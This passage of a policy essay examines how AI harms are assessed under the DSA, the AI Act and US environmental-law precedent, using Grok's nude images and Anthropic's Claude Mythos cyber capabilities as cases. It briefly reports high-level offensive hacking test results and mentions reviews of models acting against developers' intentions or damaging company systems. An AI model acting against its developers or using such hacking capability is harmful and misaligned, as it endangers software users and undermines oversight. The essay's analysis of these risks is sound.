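They call Grok a "nearly perfect example" of the third level. The ten supermarkets and ten banks in the earlier examples belong to the first. The levels help identify who has to do the assessment. A model's provider can look for a fault in its own model, and a police force can study its own patrols. No one is an obvious choice to assess the second level, since no company can test its competitors' models. On the third level, the provider and the platform have to work together, which should have been easy for Grok's provider and X because they belong to the same group.

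The criteria are less helpful for borderline cases. Hacker and colleagues set no thresholds, so two assessors could agree that a harm is large, collective and partly irreversible but disagree about whether it is systemic. They conclude that large-scale discrimination and the environmental damage from AI are systemic, and that false information from AI generally is too. Because nearly every harm on their list qualifies, a company can't use the criteria to decide which to examine first.

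### Letting the platform's assessment cover the model

The same image generator can fall under two laws. X has to assess the platform under the DSA, and xAI may have to assess the model under the AI Act if the model is classified as having systemic risk. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to spare companies double work. If a model is embedded in a very large platform, the company's corresponding duties under the AI Act are "presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

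This presumption would have worked badly for Grok. The exception depends on whether the DSA covers a risk, not on whether the platform has assessed it, and the DSA does cover sexual images of children and gender-based violence. Read literally, the presumption could give xAI credit for an assessment that X never wrote. A recital only guides the interpretation of a law, so the AI Office could probably reject that reading, but it would have to justify doing so. xAI has also signed the safety and security chapter of the AI Act's code of practice, and AI Forensics wants the AI Office to investigate whether xAI kept its commitment to consider risks from sexual images made without consent.

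The opposite problem would arise if only the AI Act applied. The Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. This risk may not be, since Hacker and colleagues note that older and simpler image models can also undress people. The AI Act also requires an impact on the EU market, which is a poor test for the harm done by a fake nude photo. The DSA has neither condition, and Hacker and colleagues therefore think it describes systemic risk better than the AI Act, though it is the older law.

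In their view, the presumption in recital 118 would be justified only if the combined assessment had three parts. X would have to assess how Grok changes each of the platform's existing risks, xAI would have to assess how the model's risks change once it is on X, and somebody would then have to look for risks that neither X nor Grok has alone. The December images required both Grok, which can undress people in photos in seconds, and X, which has the photos and an audience. A user of Grok alone would have to bring the photo and find the audience.

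The Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, took the approach of recital 118 further. According to Hacker and colleagues, the proposal's recital 15 left the advance examination of such combined systems entirely to the Commission's DSA team. Dealing with a single team would at least save X and xAI from answering the same questions twice. But that team usually deals with moderation and recommender systems, and unless it also has people who can test an image model, the model will again receive only a paragraph on "generative AI".

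The amended AI Act addresses the images more directly by banning AI "nudification" tools. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. The ban is clearer than Article 34 because a company doesn't have to rate a risk to know that it can't sell such a tool. But the ban is also another list of forbidden uses, and lawmakers added nudification only after millions of images had appeared.

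### Naming a harm is not assessing it

The DSA's assessment has one clear advantage over the others discussed here: it names harms to society. A platform has to write about elections, public health and violence against women, even if it can't identify any user whose rights it has violated. The AI Act's form for deployers has no headings for harms of this kind.

Critics doubt that companies and regulators mean the same thing by "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues summarise several objections. The law never defines the term, so platforms can negotiate its meaning and governments can press for a definition that suits them. It is also often unclear whether a problem is systemic or only local. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem", in which experts from different fields can study the same platform properly and reach incompatible accounts of its risks. With Grok, for example,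 a computer scientist might count sexual images, a lawyer might count the illegal ones, and a sociologist might interview women who had stopped posting. The law does not specify whose result should decide the risk rating.

Defining the term more precisely would help only to a limited extent. X rated child sexual abuse material a low risk, although it is illegal everywhere in the EU and comes first on the DSA's list. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, identified the well-known risk of scam advertisements but apparently learned little from doing so. Some of these advertisements show AI-generated versions of public figures recommending an investment. On 3 December 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the probability and severity of this risk. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services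 Act* (2026) describes the risk as largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, while users in the EU saw such advertisements billions of times. Meta can still contest the finding.

That case also shows how slow enforcement is. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and took two years and eight months to reach a preliminary view. Grok generated its 4.4 million images in nine days. Only the assessment before launch could have helped against harm that fast, and nobody outside the company can normally tell whether that assessment exists until something has gone wrong. If platforms had to send the Commission a short report before adding an image generator, even if they didn't have to wait for approval, the Commission would have seen the gap in X's reports on the first day.

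Outsiders could check more if platforms let them. Bouchaud found the pattern using only public posts, within two days of the end of the sampling period. But Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent, a problem that goes well beyond Grok. A platform that rates its own risks as low and also controls who may check that rating is under little pressure to get it right.

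On balance, the DSA is an improvement for harms that platforms spread, because platforms can be punished for failing to assess them. It would have covered Grok on X if X had applied it. It covers much less of what people do with a chat assistant elsewhere, unless the Commission also designates the assistant as a very large service. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission was considering this for ChatGPT's search function.

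### Dependence on a few companies

Even an honest report by X would omit one harm to society. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that a few companies increasingly control the chips, data centres, models and sales channels that everyone else's AI depends on. Their decisions then start to work like private rules. For example, a provider can decide what research its model may be used for, or close an account, and the customer has to accept it.

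No particular use of AI produces this harm. Suppose that 100 hospitals each choose an assistant for writing medical letters, assess it carefully, and correctly find it accurate and safe. If 90 choose the same supplier, that supplier can later double its price or change its terms, and most of the country's hospitals will have to agree or spend a year retraining their staff. All 100 assessments would still be correct. The ten banks shared a fault in their model, but here the model has no fault, so neither more thorough testing nor a longer list of uses would help.

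Marciniak does not regard concentration as a human rights violation in itself, since large companies can also provide reliable services and make good tools widely available. The risk to rights is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to challenge them. A market with several suppliers can still carry this risk, because competing models may run in the same company's data centres. Some people who are not customers are also harmed. In London, a shortage of electricity capacity has delayed new housing in areas where data centres compete for grid connections.

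There is better evidence for how lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier, could happen than for how much harm it does. Marciniak reviews studies and official documents from several countries but does not try to measure the total effect. Other researchers have paid less attention to lock-in than to bias or false information. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted their concerns into 14 categories, from harm to individuals to harm to the natural world. Comparatively few of the papers concentrated on lock-in, so an assessor who works from the literature is likely to consider it late, if at all.

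The DSA doesn't solve this problem, because Article 34 requires each platform to assess the risks of its own service. Marciniak recommends combining rights-based impact assessments with competition policy, technical standards that make switching easier, and public computing capacity for research. In the hospital example, the health ministry would have to do at least part of the assessment. It could count how many hospitals depend on each supplier and find out how long switching would take, much as a planning authority can assess a whole programme of roads instead of one road at a time. An individual hospital cannot do this in its own assessment, and has little reason to try, because it gets the same good product however many other hospitals already use the supplier.

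## How environmental law widened the assessment of single projects

Environmental assessment began with single projects, and regulators later had to widen its scope. Their experience matters for AI because the people who proposed impact assessments for algorithms took the idea from environmental law. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes its framework for public agencies as similar to an environmental impact assessment. Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms, told Canadian members of parliament that such proposals "owe a debt" to environmental assessment, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Sandvig also doubted that they would be enough, because the group of harms nobody can foresee may be "quite large".

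The model for these proposals is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Before a federal agency builds or approves a major project that would significantly affect the environment, it must write a detailed statement of the effects and alternatives. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* credits the Act with giving environmental scientists a role in decisions about power plants, pipelines, bridges and highways. Each of these projects has a site, an owner and a construction start date.

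### Adding up many small effects

In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The U.S. Supreme Court describes the Forest Service's environmental impact statement on the resort in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The ski slopes themselves would have no measurable effect on air quality, but a growing number of homes and hotels on private land in the valley below would burn wood for heat. Unless someone took countermeasures, this growth would push air quality below the state's standards even without the resort, and a larger resort would make it worse. Assessing each building separately would have missed this combined effect.

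Federal rules required the Forest Service to look at the valley as well. *Regulations For Implementing The Procedural Provisions Of The National Environmental Policy Act* (2005) reprints the regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued for all agencies in 1978. They defined a cumulative impact as the effect of a project added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, no matter who carries them out. The EU AI Act does not include cumulative impact in its list for fundamental rights assessments. If it did, a bank would have to ask which other lenders use the same model, and state in its assessment if it didn't know.

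A single applicant can't easily add up everybody's effects, so American agencies also write "programmatic" statements about a whole series of projects. In 1973 a federal appeals court told the Atomic Energy Commission to write one about its programme to develop breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. Commercial plants were still years away, so the case is a closer precedent for general-purpose AI than the assessment of a road. The court held that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable", but that it could not avoid writing a statement just because doing so required some forecasting. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) quoted this passage when it revised its rules.

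Once a general statement exists, later ones can refer to it and deal only with what is new. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this for nuclear plants whose owners wanted to run them for up to twenty more years. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (3d Cir. 2009), the NRC examined 92 environmental issues and settled 69 of them for all plants at once. It left 21 for each applicant to assess and kept the other two to assess plant by plant.

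SURF divided the work on Microsoft 365 Copilot in much the same way. For credit scoring, a banking supervisor could test once whether a popular model gives lower scores to people with foreign names, and how much its scores vary. Each bank would then need to examine only its own instructions, applicants and cut-off score.

The drawback is that every later assessment inherits any mistake in the general one, and the mistake becomes harder to challenge. For example, New Jersey argued that one old plant was more vulnerable than the NRC had assumed in its general statement. The Third Circuit replied that the state should have asked the NRC to change its rule or waive it for that plant.

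The EU made the assessment of plans a general duty in Directive 2001/42/EC. Public authorities must assess plans and programmes for sectors such as energy, transport and land use before adopting them, if the plans set the framework for approving later projects. The assessment must cover cumulative effects and reasonable alternatives. Member states must then monitor the plan's effects, partly to catch harm that nobody foresaw.

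An assessment of a plan can also address questions that come too late when a single project is assessed. A company that wants to build a motorway can compare two routes, but only a transport ministry can consider whether a railway would be better. Similarly, a hospital can compare two AI assistants for writing medical letters, while a health ministry can consider whether 90 hospitals should depend on the same supplier.

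### Disasters that probably won't happen

The 1978 regulations also covered cases where an agency could not find out how serious a harm would be, because the research was too expensive or nobody knew how to do it. If the agency still wanted to go ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. For a proposed oil port, this meant describing what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo.

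Many agencies and companies disliked the rule. In 1983 the Council on Environmental Quality proposed that the duty should apply only above some minimum probability, but it withdrew the proposal after critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of rare but severe harms. The critics had a point. A hazard with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing a million people causes an average of 10 deaths a year (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000), as many as a hazard that kills exactly ten people every year. A probability threshold could remove the first hazard from the assessment and keep the second.

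The Council abolished worst-case analysis in 1986 because it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency that could not get the information had to do four things:

1. state that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
2. explain why it mattered;
3. summarise the credible scientific evidence;
4. evaluate the likely effects, using methods that scientists generally accept.

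The rule still covered unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". The agency did not have to give a probability for a catastrophe, but it had to report responsible opposing views.

The ski resort became the test case. The Forest Service estimated that development around the resort might reduce the valley's deer herd by 15%, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than 50%. In a herd of about 30,000, those losses would be 4,500 and more than 15,000 deer. An appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis, but in May 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA itself had never required one and that the Council had good reasons for changing its rule. The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost, because the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency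 action".

*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* points out that while the Court was preparing its opinion, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. The spill overwhelmed efforts to contain it. It shows that a "worst case" was not always far-fetched, though it doesn't prove that the old rule was better.

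The 1986 rule is probably the better guide for AI. A tanker can't spill more than its cargo, but an assessor can keep adding steps to a scenario about a chat model until it ends in human extinction. Requiring evidence limits this. The duty to report opposing views would also be useful, because AI experts disagree at least as much as the two agencies did about the deer. A company that rated a hazard as improbable would have to publish the higher estimates next to its own.

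The phrase "credible scientific evidence" is harder to apply, since there may be no such evidence for a harm that has never happened. Tests of a model's capabilities can provide some, but a company that only has to summarise existing evidence has a reason not to run them. The American rule partly solved this problem by requiring an agency to obtain information essential to its choice unless the cost was exorbitant. Most tests cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

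### Whether to assess an attack

After 11 September 2001, people living near nuclear plants wanted the NRC to assess terrorism as well as accidents. One dispute was over a new store for used fuel at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. The NRC refused for four reasons: an attack was too remote a consequence of its licence, nobody could calculate the risk, NEPA no longer required worst-case analysis, and a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected all four in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2006).

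The judges doubted that attacks were too remote to assess, since the NRC was conducting a "top to bottom" security review because of them. They also held that an assessor doesn't need to know the exact probability of an attack. The NRC could examine likely weapons, the plant's weak points and the possible release of radiation without that figure, and already did so in its security work.

On the third reason, the court thought the NRC had confused an unlikely event with a worst case. It cited the government's 1981 guidance, which gave the example of a cooling plant that would draw in an unknown number of young fish. A worst-case analysis would consider the loss of the whole fishery, along with less drastic and more likely outcomes. The residents at Diablo Canyon were asking the NRC to assess the range of effects that an attack would probably have, not the most extreme attack imaginable. The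 court accepted that the NRC might have to keep some of its findings secret, but said it could not refuse to accept information from the residents on that ground.

Three years later, the Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about Oyster Creek, an old nuclear plant in New Jersey. The state wanted the NRC to consider an attack by aircraft before renewing the plant's licence. The court required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the licence and the harm, which roughly limited the assessment to harms within the agency's control. The NRC controls the equipment inside a plant, but not the airspace above it. An attack would also require a criminal act and a failure by the agencies responsible for preventing it.

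The Third Circuit's second reason was that the NRC had already addressed the question in its general statement, which predicted that sabotage would do no more damage than a severe accident. That statement dated from 1996, five years before the attacks that prompted New Jersey's request. The court fairly noted that the state had not shown why an aircraft would cause a different kind of damage. Even so, the case shows how long a general assessment can remain in use after circumstances change.

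Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the appeals courts had split. The Ninth Circuit's stricter rule has not been very burdensome. The NRC reviewed terrorism at Diablo Canyon and concluded that it did not need a full impact statement, according to the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). The same court later applied the rule to a Navy site in San Diego and found that the Navy had complied (*SDNBCC v. USDOD*, 2016). So assessing attacks did not halt these projects, though it may not have made them much safer either.

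The company behind a chat assistant would prefer the Third Circuit's reasoning. If a fraudster used the assistant to write a thousand letters, the company would be connected to the victims only through the fraudster's crime. The Third Circuit cited an earlier decision that fertiliser makers were not responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which terrorists used their product.

But the court's emphasis on control counts against the chat company, which receives each of the fraudster's requests and can refuse them or close his account. The NRC, by contrast, can't close the airspace over New Jersey. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download is more like the fertiliser maker, although it still chooses whether to publish. The Ninth Circuit's point about probability also applies, because a provider can study what a fraudster would ask for and how much the model would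 help without knowing how many fraudsters there are.

### How the American duties shrank

The Council on Environmental Quality's power to write binding regulations came from an order that President Carter issued in 1977 and President Trump later rescinded. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), the Council concluded that it might no longer have the authority to issue such rules, and it withdrew all of them effective 11 April 2025. The withdrawn rules included the one on unlikely catastrophes and the definition of cumulative impacts. The Council had already removed that definition in 2020 and restored it in 2022.

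A final rule confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that agencies still had to follow their own regulations, many of them decades old. NEPA itself remains in force because only Congress can repeal it.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what NEPA requires. The case concerned a planned crude-oil railway of about 88 miles in Utah. Opponents wanted the federal transport board to assess the additional drilling at one end and the refining at the other. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court ruled 8–0 that the board did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time or place. In *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (2025), Kranz and Perls add that agencies can leave out effects beyond their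 control. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2025).

Almost every use of a general-purpose model happens later, somewhere else and under another company's control. Under the Court's reasoning, releasing the model would be like building the railway, and using it for loans or letters would be like drilling the oil wells. That reasoning does not bind European regulators, and the AI Act expressly covers risks that spread from a model into other companies' products. But a provider that wanted a short assessment could still make the same argument.

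The regulations were more than 46 years old, but the Council removed them in less than seven weeks and without a vote in Congress. Duties are harder to remove if they are in a statute. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice contains many of the details on assessing a model's systemic risks, and a future Commission could accept a weaker code without amending the AI Act. Statutes can change too, and EU lawmakers have already postponed the high-risk rules.

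### Cumulative questions in the Council of Europe's method

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems, includes environmental law's questions about cumulative effects. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its method covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the assessment into four parts. The assessor first analyses the context, including the system's purpose, and decides whether the risk justifies going further. The assessor then consults people whom the system may affect, assesses the impacts in detail, and plans measures against them.

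For each impact, the assessor considers four factors:

- scale: how serious the harm is;
- scope: how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and for how long it lasts;
- reversibility: how far it is possible to restore the people affected to their earlier situation;
- probability: how likely the harm is.

Under scope, HUDERIA adds some "big picture" questions. One is whether the system could contribute to wider harm when it operates alongside others that serve similar purposes. Another is about combined effects on the environment or public health. These questions widen the assessment of an AI system roughly as the cumulative impact rule widened the assessment of the chalets.

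In the earlier example, 700 reliable borrowers born abroad score below 50 at the first bank each year. Suppose they all apply to a second bank. If it uses unrelated software with the same 14% error rate, about 98 of them (700 × 0.14) will fail again, and the other 602 can still get their loans. If it uses the same model with similar instructions, nearly all 700 may fail again. An assessor who looked only at the first bank would probably call the harm reversible, because customers can go elsewhere. Asking about similar systems would give the assessor reason to doubt that.

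However, the first bank can't find out from HUDERIA what its competitors use. The method also begins with the system's purpose and the people affected, the same fields that the maker of a chat assistant leaves empty. Assessors should consider misuse and uses beyond the intended purpose, but the method offers no new way to find them. HUDERIA is voluntary, so an organisation can adopt parts of it and leave out the cumulative questions.

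### A map and an authority for a general-purpose model

Other recent proposals go beyond the single use. Hacker and colleagues want a combined assessment of a model and the platform that spreads its output, and Marciniak wants impact assessments to work together with competition policy. Assessing everything that people do with one model is harder than assessing a road programme, because the model has no equivalent of the programme's map or of the authority that can change it.

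| | Road programme | One assistant for all government offices | A model that any company can build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Planned routes and traffic forecasts | A list of offices and their tasks | Usage records and customer lists, mostly in the provider's hands |
| Authority | Transport ministry | The team that negotiates the contract | The AI Office for the model; other regulators for its uses |
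| Time to assess | Before adopting the plan | Before signing the contract | Before release, and again as uses appear |
| Alternatives | Other routes, or a railway | Another supplier, or several | Delay, safeguards or limits on particular uses |

The analogy works well for the government assistant, because someone proposes the programme, knows roughly which offices will take part, and can refuse to sign. The Dutch team that assessed Copilot for central government was in nearly this position.

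It works much less well for the model in the last column, because nobody planned its uses. Environmental law has the same gap. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted the government to assess coal mining across the Northern Great Plains as a whole. The Supreme Court ruled that it didn't have to, because no agency had proposed a plan for the region. The Court added that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time. The European directive similarly applies only to plans that a public authority prepares or adopts. If 200 banks independently choose the same model, there is no such plan, so neither law would require an assessment of their combined use.

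A regulator could map some of a model's uses afterwards. Suppose a banking supervisor requires every lender to name the model behind its scoring software. If 200 of them name the same one, the supervisor can test it once, add up the wrongful refusals and order the banks to change their cut-offs. This would reveal the 60,000 refusals a year that neither the banks' forms nor the supplier's report had to include. But the supervisor could not order the supplier to retrain its model, and the AI Office, which deals with the supplier, knows little about lending, so the two would have to share their findings. For uses that no regulator supervises, such as asking for advice about a marriage, only the provider's records could show how the model is used.

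AI models also differ from construction projects in when they need assessment. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst suggests that regulators find the "pause points" in development at which companies can pass on information. A road project has an obvious pause point before construction starts. A model's release is another, but a later update or a new group of users may matter just as much. Since 2023, NEPA has let American agencies rely on a programmatic statement for five years without reviewing it, unless circumstances change substantially. With a frontier model, circumstances will nearly always change that much, so a supervisor's general assessment of credit scoring would need updates at intervals closer to the six months in the EU's code of practice.

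## Catastrophic hazards and the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them find and repair flaws in important software before criminals could exploit them. A severe enough attack on such software could be a catastrophe, meaning mass death or the lasting breakdown of vital institutions. As far as anyone knows, no AI model has caused one. Assessing this risk therefore means assessing a harm that has never happened, a problem that the chatbots and image generators did not raise.

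### How Anthropic found the capability

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the new model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had used it successfully.

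Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos specifically to exploit software, so this was not an intended use at the time. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also make the model better at repairing flaws. Cybersecurity became the intended use later, when Anthropic's contracts restricted its partners to it. An assessor who waited for a stated purpose could not have started until April, and would then have assessed only defensive uses.

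According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company began using an early version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Carlini and colleagues describe about a month of security testing before the announcement, so much of that work probably came after Anthropic's staff had started using the model.

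Outsiders also tested it, including the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first two rows of this table come from Anthropic and the last two from the institute.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws in real software from a general description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
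| Turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, without some of its usual protections | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Average steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated attacks completed from start to finish | None | 3 of 10 |

The apparent size of the jump depends on the test. A company that ran only the first test would have seen fairly ordinary progress, but on the second the model went from almost never succeeding to succeeding routinely.

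Most of the people at risk from Claude Mythos's cyber capabilities have never used the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the defensive programme, lists banking, medical records, logistics and power grids among the systems that run on flawed software. It also mentions attacks on individual hospitals and schools, which can endanger lives without being catastrophic.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos. Under that policy, the system card reviews chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research, and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. Hacking, the main reason for withholding the model, is covered in a separate chapter. This suggests that a fixed list of catastrophic hazards can leave out important risks, just as a fixed list of uses can. The EU's code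 of practice is better on this point because it requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess cyber offence.

The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Carlini and colleagues had explained that more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would help attackers. They instead published digital fingerprints of some findings, which will let outsiders check later that Anthropic had them.

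Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in exploiting flaws. This contradicts Schneier less than it seems to, because his complaint is about finding flaws. Anthropic itself accepts that many public models can already find large numbers of them. So there is good evidence of a jump, but mostly in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

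The restriction did not last long. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Eighteen days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current versions, Fable 5.2 for everyone and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, as the same underlying model. The ability itself is still there, so the public is relying on the safeguards around the model and on Anthropic's checks of its customers.

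### What one customer would have recorded

Suppose a bank with early access to Claude Mythos had assessed its own use of the model in April 2026. The purpose would be to find flaws in the bank's payment software. The setting would be a test network, and the affected people would be the bank's customers and programmers. The harms might include false alarms, a crash during testing, and a leak of the list of unrepaired flaws.

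Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, found 400 serious flaws in its own systems with Mythos Preview. If the bank found as many and repaired ten a week, it would need 40 weeks to fix them all, and a thief who obtained the list early would learn of flaws the bank had not yet repaired. A careful assessor would anticipate this risk, and the bank could act to reduce it.

All of that would be correct and useful, but it would not mention a patient in another country whose hospital goes offline because someone else misused the same model. The bank doesn't know about the patient and has no control over the attacker. If asked to consider misuse, the bank would add a dishonest employee and perhaps an intruder on the test network, but still nobody outside its own systems.

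Other customers would have recorded even less. After June, a publisher could use Fable to check the spelling in its catalogue, and it would have no reason to discuss power grids in its assessment. A criminal gang would not write an assessment. Someone who read every customer's form would have found the capability described mainly as a way to improve security.

### Where the affected person goes missing

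Anthropic could have assessed the hazard itself by the usual method, which starts from the people affected and their rights. But there is a serious argument that this method is poorly suited to catastrophic hazards.

The first problem is that "everyone who depends on electricity" excludes almost nobody, so the assessor has no idea whom to consult or whom to protect first. Nobody can name the individual victims either, but that matters less. The supermarket in the earlier example couldn't name its rejected applicants, and only needed to know what kind of people they were and roughly how many.

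*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the central danger as defenders failing to keep pace with attackers. The likelihood of harm therefore also depends on how fast other people, many of them volunteers, repair their software. The danger could double or halve over a year even if a model's test scores stayed the same. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 2,736 findings of all kinds in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, of which 202, or about 7%, were fixed.

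An AI catastrophe would also be unprecedented, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that statisticians disagree about how to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred. Suppose that dangerous models have existed for three years without a catastrophe. One assessor estimates the yearly probability from the record alone and gets 0%. Another adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary quiet year to the record and gets 20%. A third asks which probabilities the record can rule out. Even if the yearly probability were 63%, three quiet years in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), so the third assessor can rule out very little.

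None of these estimates is very reliable. A company that wants a low figure can choose the first method and collect as little data as possible, so that it misses events it would otherwise have to count. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of practice "risk hacking". They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the interpretation chosen.

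The last part of the argument is that losing a whole society is worse than the sum of individual losses. If a fire destroys one house, the family can stay with neighbours and claim on its insurance. If every house in the country burns down, no neighbour has a spare room and the insurer goes bankrupt. The survivors may also lose the courts, land registers and medical records they would need to rebuild.

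The philosopher Derek Parfit took this further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents everything that later generations would have done. One can reject Parfit's view and still accept the point about neighbours and insurers, which requires only that people depend on one another.

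I expect the third parties and the missing precedent to cause assessors the most practical trouble of these difficulties, since both affect the estimate of likelihood. The other two mainly affect how an assessor describes the harm, and a better form could probably fix that.

### A thousand deaths divided among 10,000 deployers

A set of honest assessments can miss a large risk. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year.

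Now suppose that 10,000 organisations deploy the model and the risk divides evenly among them. Each one's share of the 1 in 10,000 probability is 1 in 100 million, which is "negligible" or something close to it on a typical scale. All 10,000 organisations can truthfully record that rating, although the expected toll is still 1,000 deaths a year.

An assessor who calls a deployer's share of the risk negligible has judged its probability without its severity. A one in 100 million chance per year of 10 million deaths is 0.1 expected deaths a year, equivalent to one death every ten years. A delivery company whose vans killed someone that often would not call the risk negligible.

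A provider can do the same thing without any deployers, by changing what it counts as an event. Gasiola and colleagues note that a single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year can be much higher. If the 10,000 deployers each send a million requests a year, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100 trillion per request, which adds up to about 1 in 200 over 50 years.

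The even split makes the deployers' forms look more useful than they may be, because it gives each deployer some risk to record. Nearly all of the risk might instead come from one customer who wants to cause harm, in which case the other 9,999 would be right to leave the catastrophe out of their forms.

Somebody therefore has to assess the risk as a whole. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* sensibly says that an organisation should take on an assessment if it has substantially more information or ability to act than others in the supply chain. For a catastrophe like this one, that organisation is normally the provider. The profile also says that developers should look for failures that could affect many important uses at once, and track serious risks even when they cannot yet measure them.

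Even the provider can lose the risk again if it uses a crude matrix. Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Compare the catastrophe with a chatbot that gives people the wrong opening hours:

| | Catastrophe | Wrong opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once in 10,000 years | 100,000 times a year |
| Effect each time | 10 million deaths | A wasted trip of two hours |
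| Likelihood score | 1 | 5 |
| Severity score | 5 | 2 |
| Product | 5 | 10 |
| Expected loss per year | 1,000 deaths | 200,000 hours |

The matrix scores the wasted trips as twice as important as the deaths. But if each person who dies would have lived another 40 years, 1,000 deaths take away about 350 million hours of life, roughly 1,750 times as many as the trips waste. The matrix gets this wrong because its steps are far too small. A severity of 5 counts as two and a half times a severity of 2, when the real difference is a factor of trillions.

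Matrices that don't multiply scores have similar problems. In the matrix OpenAI's team used for Codex, an improbable catastrophe and a frequent minor harm receive the same label, "acceptable after review". A company can fix its matrix by making each step represent a factor of ten and adding as many steps as it needs. But it will still have to find the probability, which was given in this example.

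### Rights without a named victim

Human rights lawyers have a good reply to part of the argument about affected people, because the European Court of Human Rights has long required states to protect life from dangerous activities, even when nobody could have identified the victims in advance.

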